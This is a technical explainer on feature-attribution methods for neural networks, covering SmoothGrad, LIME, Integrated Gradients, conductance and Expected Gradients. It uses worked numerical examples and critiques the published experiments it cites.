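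"Argmin" means the g with the smallest expected loss. G is the set of permitted simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. Z is the distribution of the noise ξ, which each method either adds to the input or multiplies by the input. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. Gradient matching uses the squared distance between their gradients, and squared error uses the squared difference between their outputs.

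| Method | Neighbourhood of the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise added, σ → 0 | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Squared error |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a random number from a to 1, a → 1 | Gradient matching |
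| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with weights that yield Shapley values | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error |

For a linear model w·x, the three methods that add noise return the weights wᵢ, while the other five return the products wᵢxᵢ. As a sanity check, Han and colleagues test whether a method recovers the weights, which is much like the axiom of linear agreement. For continuous data, they recommend the methods that pass, or versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that omit the final multiplication by the input.

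C-LIME, a version of LIME with continuous noise, fits outputs instead of gradients, yet it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad when the number of noisy copies is large. This follows from Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian noise:

E[f(x₀ + ξ)·ξ] = σ² · E[∇f(x₀ + ξ)].

The left side measures how the output varies with the noise, and a user can estimate it without gradients. For other distributions, the two kinds of fit can differ. For example, let f = x³ and let P put equal weight on −1 and 1. The derivative is 3 at both points, so the average gradient is 3, but the line that best fits the outputs −1 and 1 has slope 1. For a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both slopes are 3.

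Han and colleagues also tested the framework on neural networks that predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and on others that predict whether borrowers keep up with their payments. They explained 100 predictions with seven of the methods, once with Captum's implementation and once by fitting the corresponding linear model. The two versions gave very similar scores.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

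Because each method approximates the network over its own neighbourhood, Han and colleagues argue that none can be best for all neighbourhoods. Their theorem uses the distance

d(f, G) = min over g in G of the maximum loss over all inputs,

which is the worst error of the simple model whose worst error is smallest. Suppose an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀. The theorem states that there is always another neighbourhood in which its maximum loss is at least d(f, G).

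The proof finds the input where g* has the largest loss and uses the line from x₀ to that input as the second neighbourhood. No simple model has a largest loss below d(f, G), so the loss of g* at that input is at least d(f, G).

In the running example, let x₁ range from 1 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The gradients (x₂, x₁) then fill a square centred at (0, 2). The centre has the smallest worst-case error of any vector, and its squared distance from each corner is 2, so d = 2. The plain gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 3), which has no error at that record, but its squared distance from the gradient at (1, −1), which is (−1, 1), is 8. The line from (3, 1) to (1, −1) is therefore a neighbourhood where this explanation has a maximum loss above 2.

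This worst-case result implies little about the neighbourhoods people normally use. It concerns the maximum loss, whereas the methods minimise the average. Along the line in the example, the average loss is about 2.7 and the maximum is 8. If a network behaved strangely only near the far end of the line, the average could be close to zero. The far end may also be a long way from x₀ and unlike any real input.

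The proof also does not establish a trade-off between neighbourhoods. It never uses the assumption that g* fits well in the first neighbourhood, so the conclusion applies equally to an explanation that fits badly everywhere. The same explanation can be best for many ordinary neighbourhoods. In the running example, (1, 3) is the best vector for every Gaussian centred on (3, 1), although its error, 2σ², grows with the width.

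A function can be easy to approximate over a small neighbourhood. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) considers functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Within a distance of δ/L from the input, a constant approximates such a function with an error of at most δ. But a constant gives every feature a score of zero, so a close fit to the outputs doesn't guarantee useful scores.

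Han and colleagues conclude from the theorem that one should specify a neighbourhood before looking for the best explanation, but there is a simpler reason to do so. The best vector is the average gradient over P, so two distributions with different average gradients, such as those for classes A and B, have different best vectors.

Han and colleagues also offer an experiment in support of the theorem. They altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, counting smaller changes as better. When they set the features to zero, the five methods that return wᵢxᵢ for a linear model did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. They report consistent results across all their models, including a linear regression, for which d(f, G) = 0 and the theorem implies nothing. For a linear model, setting feature i to zero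 changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, while adding noise changes it by wᵢ times the noise. The experiment may therefore reflect the difference between attribution and influence more than a conflict between neighbourhoods.

### Choosing the width of the Gaussian

A function with a small ripple shows the problem at each extreme. Let

f(x) = sin x + 0.01 · sin 100x, with derivative cos x + cos 100x.

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, but it contributes as much to the derivative as the main wave does. Gaussian smoothing of width σ multiplies the main wave's derivative by e^(−σ²/2) and the ripple's by e^(−5000σ²), so the ripple disappears at a much smaller width than the main wave does.

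| Width σ | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 0.031 | Score at x = 3.142 | Variance of the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1 |

The plain gradient gives very different scores to the first two inputs, which are almost identical. At σ = 0.05, the scores follow the main wave, which rises at the first two inputs and falls at the third. At σ = 3, the Gaussian covers both rising and falling parts of the wave, so the scores are close to zero and barely depend on the input. The variance is already 0.5 at the middle width, because averaging smooths the score but doesn't remove the ripple from the model.

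Real networks have no such formula, so users mostly follow a convention. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. On the image classifier Inception v3, noise of 10% to 20% seemed to give sharp maps that kept the structure of the image, although the ideal level depended on the image. Using more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies and noise of 5% to 20%.

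This convention is based on how the maps look. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more visually coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, but they had no correct answer to compare the maps with. They also acknowledged that the noise in a plain gradient might accurately describe the network. If scattered pixels matter to the network's decision, a smoother map is less accurate. Smoothing also doesn't necessarily solve the opposite problem, saturation, in which an important feature has almost no local gradient. Saturation is one motivation for Integrated Gradients.

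Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on two non-overlapping parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same test image. The SmoothGrad maps could be much more alike than the plain gradients, but they could also differ considerably from the plain gradients they replaced. Ye and Farnia prove an upper limit on how much a map depends on the training sample, and this limit falls as the Gaussian's width σ rises. Their upper limit on the map's distance from the plain gradient rises in proportion to σ. They suggest favouring closeness to the plain gradient when debugging a misclassification, and stability when using the network to learn about the world, which implies a narrower Gaussian for debugging.

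The usual widths are also less local than they seem. With m features, the noise has a typical length of σ√m. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, m is 150,528. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.15, nearly every noisy copy lies about 58 units from the original, which is about 15% of the 388 units between an entirely black image and an entirely white one.

Some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies aren't valid images. At σ = 0.2, a mid-grey pixel leaves the valid range in about 1% of copies, and a black pixel does so in half of them at any σ. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that almost every SmoothGrad map relied on out-of-range values, which made up as much as 12.62% of the total. It attributes part of the noise that remains after smoothing to them. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) recommends choosing σ so that samples stay within the valid range at a set confidence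 level.

Even noisy copies within the valid range can be unrealistic. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that Gaussian noise ignores the dependencies between features, so a local model may fit the network's erratic behaviour away from the data. Smoothing doesn't necessarily remove the effects of such behaviour. For example, the models x₁ and −4x₁ + 5x₂ have the same outputs on data where x₂ = x₁, but they still get different scores at every smoothing width.

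Local models can also be fitted to real records near the input instead of noisy copies. Li and colleagues study methods that fit many local models to one shared dataset, where neighbourhood width involves a different trade-off. Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, so explanations hold up better on new data, but each local model has to cover more varied behaviour and tends to fit less closely.

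## Averaging along a line from a baseline: Integrated Gradients

Averaging over a small neighbourhood may not help with saturation, because the output can be flat throughout that neighbourhood. For example, once an image contains enough evidence for "cat", a little more or less may not change the score. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values.

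The average gradient along the line is a distributional influence, and multiplying it by the difference between the input and the baseline turns it into an attribution. Researchers who extended the method to hidden units disagreed about whether a score without this multiplication can be trusted.

### An average gradient and a multiplication

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

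IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the points in between are dimmed copies of the input image. For text, the baseline can replace each word's embedding with a vector of zeros.

The integral gives every point on the line the same weight, so it is the average gradient over a uniform distribution P on the line. In the notation of distributional influence,

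IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · χᵢ(f, P).

Leino and colleagues therefore call the influence over this line only "similar" to Integrated Gradients. In their paper on BERT, Lu and colleagues write that distributional influence over the line "reduces to" Integrated Gradients, but their definition has no factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so this is true only if every feature differs from its baseline value by exactly 1. They also describe a path from the baseline to the input, but their printed formula starts at the input and leads away from the baseline, so anyone who used it would average over the wrong inputs.

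In the running example, f = x₁·x₂, with the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (3α, α), where the gradient is (α, 3α). The average of α is 0.5, so the influences are (0.5, 1.5). Multiplying them by (3, 1) gives attributions of (1.5, 1.5), which add up to the score of 3. The table shows two more inputs with the same baseline.

| Input | Output | Influence over the line | Attribution |
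|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (3, 0) | 0 | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

At (3, 0), x₂ is at its baseline value, so its attribution is zero, but its influence is 1.5 because raising it would raise the output. At (1, −1), the influence of x₂ is positive for the same reason, but its attribution is negative because x₂ is below its baseline value, which has lowered the output.

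### Completeness

The attributions in each row of the table add up to the output because the output at (0, 0) is zero. In general, they add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the input. This property is called completeness.

To derive it, treat the output along the line as a function of α alone, φ(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, its slope is

φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′)).

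Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out that most deep networks have a baseline where the prediction is near zero. With such a baseline, the attributions add up to roughly the prediction itself. The sum of the influences, which is 2 for the input (3, 1), has no comparable meaning.

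Multiplying the plain gradient by the input doesn't achieve completeness either. At (3, 1) the products are (3, 3), which add up to 6, twice the score. The line average avoids this double counting because the gradient grows steadily from zero at the baseline, so its average is half its final value.

Completeness doesn't determine how the features share the total, because it holds for any path from the baseline to the input. If x₁ rises from 0 to 3 first, while x₂ stays at 0, the output stays at 0. Then x₂ rises from 0 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 3, so x₂ gets all the credit and the attributions are (0, 3). If x₂ rises first, the attributions are (3, 0).

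The choice of a straight line therefore needs its own justification. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* derives the family of path methods from four axioms: completeness, linearity, dummy (a feature that never affects the output gets zero) and non-decreasing positivity. Non-decreasing positivity rules out negative attributions if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values to their actual ones. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* adds the same axiom to repair the original uniqueness proof. Replacing non-decreasing positivity with symmetric monotonicity, which compares partial derivatives along the line, singles out the straight line. All of these results assume completeness, so they can't persuade someone who sees no reason to require it.

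### Saturation

A function of one feature shows what the line adds. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the plain gradient is 0. SmoothGrad with a noise width of 0.15 also gives practically 0, because only noise of more than six standard deviations would reach the sloped part. On the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is ½, so the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output.

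| Input x | Output | Plain gradient | Influence over the line from 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

With a single feature, the average gradient is the change in output divided by the length of the line. It falls from 0.5 at x = 2 to 0.1 at x = 10 because the function is flat along more of the line, while the attribution remains 1. A small influence over a line can therefore mean that the feature had its effect near the baseline and then saturated.

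*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states the underlying requirement as an axiom called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate sensitivity at x = 2. Completeness guarantees it, because a single differing feature must account for the whole change in output. The feature's influence over the line must also be nonzero, since multiplying it by the feature's difference gives the change in output. Leino and colleagues note that distributional influence has this property only if the user specifies the baseline through the distribution of interest.

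Positive and negative gradients along the line can cancel in both the influence and the attribution. For f(x) = x(2 − x) with a baseline of 0, the gradient falls from 2 at x = 0 to −2 at x = 2 and averages 0, so both scores are 0 at x = 2. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0 here because the output is the same at both points.

### Conductance: following attribution through hidden units

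For a hidden unit, the influence over the line, which is the average of ∂g/∂zⱼ, goes by the name internal influence. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a different score called conductance, which is the amount of Integrated Gradients attribution that flows through the unit. The conductance of unit j for input feature i is

Condᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα,

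with both derivatives evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The added derivative, ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which feature i changes the unit. Summing over all input features gives the unit's total conductance.

In the running example, the slice has units z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with g = (z₁² − z₂²)/4. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the activations are (4α, 2α) and the derivatives of g are (2α, −α). Averaging the derivatives over α from 0 to 1 gives internal influences of (1, −0.5). The conductances are as follows.

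| | Through z₁ | Through z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| From x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The row totals are the Integrated Gradients attributions of the input features, and the column totals are the conductances of the units. Each set of totals adds up to the output of 3. This holds for any layer that all the information passes through, because the chain rule splits each ∂f/∂xᵢ into one term for every unit in the layer.

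### The sign counterexample

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Their example is a network that computes y = −x and then outputs y. Moving from the baseline x = 0 to the input x = 1 changes the output by −1. The unit y is the only one in its layer, but its internal influence is +1 because the output rises one for one with y. Its conductance is −1, which matches the change in output.

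The same disagreement arose over x₂ at the input (1, −1). Raising y raises the output, so +1 is the correct sensitivity. Going from the baseline to the input lowers y from 0 to −1, which lowers the output by 1, so −1 is the correct attribution. The counterexample would refute the claim that internal influence is the unit's contribution to this particular output.

They criticise two other common scores. The activation of a ReLU unit is never negative, so it can't show whether the unit raises or lowers the output. Gradient times activation can be far too large. Their example is a network that outputs ReLU(x − 1), with an input slightly below 1. This doesn't work as printed, because the ReLU is off at that input and the gradient is 0, but it works for an input slightly above 1. At x = 1.1, the output and the conductance are both 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1.

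### The 2018 experiments

Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the scores on two trained networks. One was an Inception image classifier trained on ImageNet. They scored each filter, a group of units that apply the same pattern detector at different places in the image, by adding up the scores of its units. The filter scores explained the raw score of the top predicted label.

To check the scores, they switched off one filter at a time and recorded how far the label's score dropped. They did this for the ten filters with the highest conductance in each of 100 images, then repeated this for the other methods. For the second network, a text sentiment classifier with 256 filters, they used 100 inputs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled phrases and sentences from film reviews. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the measured drops.

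| Method | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

For internal influence on the image network, the middle half of the correlations lay between 0.38 and 0.61. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation on the sentiment network to the factors that internal influence leaves out. One of these is the word embedding, whose values were mostly negative in this network.

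They then switched off several filters together, starting with those with the highest conductance. The predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 filters were removed, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images. The network has 5,484 filters, so ranking by conductance identified a very small set on which the prediction depended.

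These results are strong evidence about attribution but a poor test of influence. Switching off a filter sets its activations to zero, which changes the output by roughly the activation times the gradient, so the test artificially favours gradient times activation, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. It also puts internal influence at a disadvantage, because a unit whose activation is already zero can have a large influence, yet switching it off changes nothing. To test influence, an experimenter would have to raise each unit's activation by the same small amount and compare the changes in output.

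Leino and colleagues had found a better result for internal influence in a similar test. When they switched off units in a fully connected layer of VGG16 in order of influence, the class score fell more steeply than when they removed pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients. This doesn't contradict the 5 out of 100, because they compared hidden units with pixels, not with the same units ranked by conductance.

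In their third experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested which filters help to recognise a class. They used four sets of five ImageNet labels: five kinds of dog, five kinds of water vessel, and two random sets. For each label, they used about 30 images to score the filters and 20 to evaluate the result. They aggregated each filter's scores over a label's training images, kept the k filters with the highest aggregate score for any label, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters. This table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent across all four sets.

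| Method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

Conductance did best overall at every size, but the margins varied between the sets of labels. With 15 filters on the water vessels, internal influence was slightly ahead of conductance, at 71.95% against 70.73%, a difference of about one image. With five filters on the random set reported separately, internal influence was far behind, at 50.00% against 88.10%.

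Scores that depend on activation have an advantage in this experiment, even though it doesn't involve switching anything off. The linear classifier distinguishes the labels by how active the filters are, so an influential filter that is rarely active helps little. Activation alone did worst, though, so a good score for this purpose also needs the gradient.

Measured by conductance across about 4,000 examples, nearly all filters in the sentiment network contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. Three filters had high conductance for the phrase "not good". Many of the other sentences with high conductance for these filters also contained a negation, though some did not.

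### Whether completeness should be required

Leino and colleagues reply that critics of internal influence assume completeness from the start, and they see no reason to require it of a measure of sensitivity. No measure can satisfy both completeness and linear agreement, because linear agreement requires a linear model's scores to be its coefficients, which generally don't add up to the change in output.

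They add that completeness is optional even for attributions. They cite as evidence Philip Straffin's analysis of two indices of voting power, only one of which satisfies completeness. Which index is appropriate depends on how independently the voters decide.

For example, in a majority vote among three people, a voter is decisive when the other two disagree. If each of the others votes yes or no independently with equal probability, they disagree half the time, so each voter has a power of ½ and the powers add up to 1.5. Suppose instead that all three share the same probability of voting yes, and that every value of this probability is equally likely. The other two then disagree a third of the time, and the powers add up to 1.

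Both indices are average gradients of one function. If pᵢ is voter i's probability of voting yes, the motion passes with probability

f = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

and its derivative with respect to p₁ is p₂ + p₃ − 2p₂p₃. At the point (½, ½, ½), this is ½. Averaged along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), it is ⅓. Choosing between the indices therefore means choosing between a point mass and a line as the distribution of interest.

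The voting example supports the claim that a useful measure needn't be complete. It is weaker evidence about the multiplication, which causes the sign counterexample, because every pᵢ changes by exactly 1 along the line. Multiplying by that change makes no difference, so influence and attribution are the same.

For hidden units, the choice between influence and attribution can depend on what the user plans to do. Influence predicts how the output would change if the user raised a unit's activation by a small fixed amount, while attribution measures how much of the present output came through the unit. Leino and colleagues expect the two to have complementary uses and leave the question of which applications suit each to future work.

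They also object that the axioms behind Integrated Gradients don't require the measure to reflect the model's behaviour on realistic inputs. The dimmed photographs along the line may be unlike anything in the data, and an unsuitable baseline can distort the result. But internal influence over the same line uses the same points, so this objection to the distribution applies to both scores.

### A cheaper formula for conductance

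Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their image experiment to 100 pictures because their implementation of conductance was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found an equivalent formula that standard software can compute easily. As α increases, feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes:

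dzⱼ/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ).

Substituting this into the definition of total conductance gives

Condⱼ(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zⱼ) · (dzⱼ/dα) dα.

This applies Integrated Gradients to the hidden layer, but along the usually curved path that the activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. To estimate the integral, the user divides the input's line into n steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step, and adds up the products.

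Internal influence weights every point on the line equally, while conductance weights each point by how fast the unit's activation is changing there. A unit whose activation stays constant along the line therefore has zero conductance, whatever its internal influence.

The shortcut produces only the total for each unit. In the later version of their paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) call this a significant disadvantage, because the separate scores for each input feature help users interpret what a unit responds to. In the running example, the shortcut gives the column totals 4 and −1, but not the four numbers above them.

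Shrikumar and colleagues tested the formula on a classifier for the MNIST digits. They took the 10% of units whose activations differed most from baseline, reset them to baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance with 10 steps and 457.3 for gradient times the difference in activation, which needs only one gradient. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network without an integral, had a lower error of 422.2. In the second layer, conductance and gradient times difference both had errors of about 255, while DeepLIFT had an error of 145.7. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and conductance took 564, although better batching would have reduced the time for conductance.

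The line average therefore brought no benefit in this test. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because a single gradient fails when units saturate. A drawback of DeepLIFT is that its scores depend on how a network is built, so they can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

### Other versions for hidden units

Researchers who study language models have since adopted other ways to apply Integrated Gradients to hidden units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the definitions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They consider conductance arguably the most principled, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

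One alternative, IG-inputs, computes a unit's internal influence by averaging the gradient with respect to the unit as the input moves along its line, then multiplies this average by the unit's total change in activation. The result equals conductance if the activation changes at a constant rate along the line.

Another version, IG-activations, keeps the input fixed and moves the activations along a straight line from their baseline values. If the whole layer moves together, this is ordinary Integrated Gradients with the layer as the input. Arora and colleagues write the formula for a single unit, with the rest of the network still processing the original input. In that case, the integral exactly equals the change in output from resetting the unit to its baseline value.

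These versions give different results in a small example. Let f = x₁²·x₂, with hidden units z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₂, so that g = z₁·z₂. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

| Method | Score of z₁ | Score of z₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, both units together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

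Integrated Gradients gives the input features x₁ and x₂ attributions of 2/3 and 1/3. Since z₁ depends only on x₁ and z₂ only on x₂, one would expect each unit to get the same score as its input, and only conductance gives these scores. The 2019 version of the conductance paper makes this an axiom called partition consistency. It proves that a method cannot always satisfy the axiom if it follows a single path through the hidden layer, chosen without regard to how the lower layers compute the activations. This version justifies conductance with axioms and the class experiment, and no longer lists the ablation test as a justification.

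Arora and colleagues use RelP, which does not average along a line. It replaces the network's nonlinear operations with simpler ones that give the same output at the given input, then multiplies one gradient by the difference in activation. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient. In the running example, this turns the products (3, 3) into (1.5, 1.5), the same attributions that Integrated Gradients gives. The halving preserves completeness in the simplified network without an integral.

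They tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which measures how well a method finds the parts of a language model responsible for a particular behaviour. The selected parts form a circuit. The benchmark replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, then checks how much of the original behaviour remains. The score is the average deviation from the full model's behaviour across circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. These are the scores on Llama 3.1 for methods that rank the connections between the model's components. All scores except RelP's come from the original benchmark paper.

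| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One gradient times the difference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
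| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The two versions of Integrated Gradients are almost equal on the first three tasks, and IG-inputs is clearly better on the science questions. But a single gradient has a lower average than either. The extra gradients along the line helped slightly in the benchmark's test of ranking components instead of connections, with an average of 0.41 against 0.45.

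The comparison includes neither conductance nor internal influence without a multiplication, so a user can't tell from these scores how either would perform. Like the 2018 experiments, the benchmark replaces activations and measures the effect on the output, so it tests how well a method attributes the model's behaviour to its parts.

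## Choosing what the input is compared with

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the baseline as much as on the input. In the running example, f = x₁·x₂, the input (3, 1) gets attributions of (1.5, 1.5) with the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 3) with the baseline (3, 0), although the output is 0 at both baselines. The user can instead average the attributions over many baselines drawn from a distribution, called the reference distribution.

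The reference distribution is easy to confuse with the distribution of interest, since either can be called "the distribution". The distribution of interest determines which inputs the explanation is about, and the reference distribution determines what those inputs are compared with. For example, a doctor who wants to explain a model's predictions for older men still has to decide whether to compare these men with other older men or with everyone.

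### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines from a dataset:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′))].

x′ is a random draw from the reference distribution, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. To estimate the score, the user draws a reference, picks a random point on the line from it to the input, and multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the reference. The average over many draws approaches the exact score.

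This takes much less computation than running Integrated Gradients separately for every reference, which requires 20 to 300 gradients each time. Erion and colleagues needed to reduce the computation because they used attributions during training, to penalise a network when, for instance, neighbouring pixels got very different scores. One draw per training example at each step was enough, because the errors averaged out over many steps. Explaining a finished network takes more draws, and they used 100 for their image maps.

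In the running example, comparing (3, 1) with a single reference (r₁, r₂) gives attributions of (3 − r₁)(1 + r₂)/2 for x₁ and (1 − r₂)(3 + r₁)/2 for x₂.

| Reference | Class | Output at the reference | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | B | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, −1) | B | −3 | 0 | 6 |

Averaging these rows gives the Expected Gradients scores. The next table compares these scores with the influences obtained when the same records serve as the distribution of interest.

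| Records | Influence over these records | Attribution of (3, 1) against these records | Sum of attributions | Mean output of the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Class B | (−1, 2) | (0, 5) | 5 | −2 |
| All four | (0, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) | 3 | 0 |

The attributions in each row add up to f(3, 1), which is 3, minus the mean output of the references, as completeness requires for Expected Gradients. The influences describe the records in the row, not the input (3, 1).

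When the input is compared with class A, x₂ has zero attribution because every record in that class has the same x₂ as the input. When it is compared with class B, x₁ has zero attribution, but the reason depends on the record. The record (3, −1) has the same x₁ as the input, while (1, −1) has a different x₁ but the gradient with respect to x₁ rises from −1 to 1 along the line and averages zero. A zero attribution can mean that the feature doesn't differ or that its effects cancel.

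Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, point out that using the average of the references as a single baseline is equivalent to averaging the attributions over the references for linear models, but not in general. Suppose the references are (1, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging their attributions gives (1, 3), which adds up to 4. Using their average, (2, 0), as the baseline gives (0.5, 2.5), which adds up to 3. The totals differ because the mean output of the two references is −1, while the output at their average is 0.

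Erion and colleagues tested Expected Gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 metrics that keep or remove features according to their scores. Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of them, mostly by less than 5%. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but they calculated it as if the 18 metrics were independent tests, and the metrics are closely related. The result suggests a small, consistent advantage in that setting.

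### The reference distribution as part of the question

Users of Expected Gradients still have to choose a dataset, although Erion and colleagues present the method as removing the need to choose a baseline. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, make a similar point about SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. SHAP scores for several baselines are also the average of the scores for each baseline. Many users choose these baselines only implicitly, by running a software library.

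Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the user should choose the references deliberately, because they are part of the question the user is asking. According to the psychology research they draw on, people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the relevant references are the essays that got an A− rather than all the essays.

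They applied this to a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval. Compared with all applications, whose average risk was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of about zero. Compared with accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest attribution in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. An applicant who asks why others got a loan and they didn't needs the comparison with accepted applications. The comparison with all applications would suggest that credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection.

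This example uses Shapley values, which are computed by replacing features with the reference's values instead of following a line from the reference to the input. The argument also applies to Expected Gradients because both methods average scores that are each computed against a single reference.

Chen and colleagues developed DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT scores over many references. They used it to explain a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When he was compared with the whole study population, which includes many women and younger people, his age and sex were very important. When he was compared with older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more because he was active for that group.

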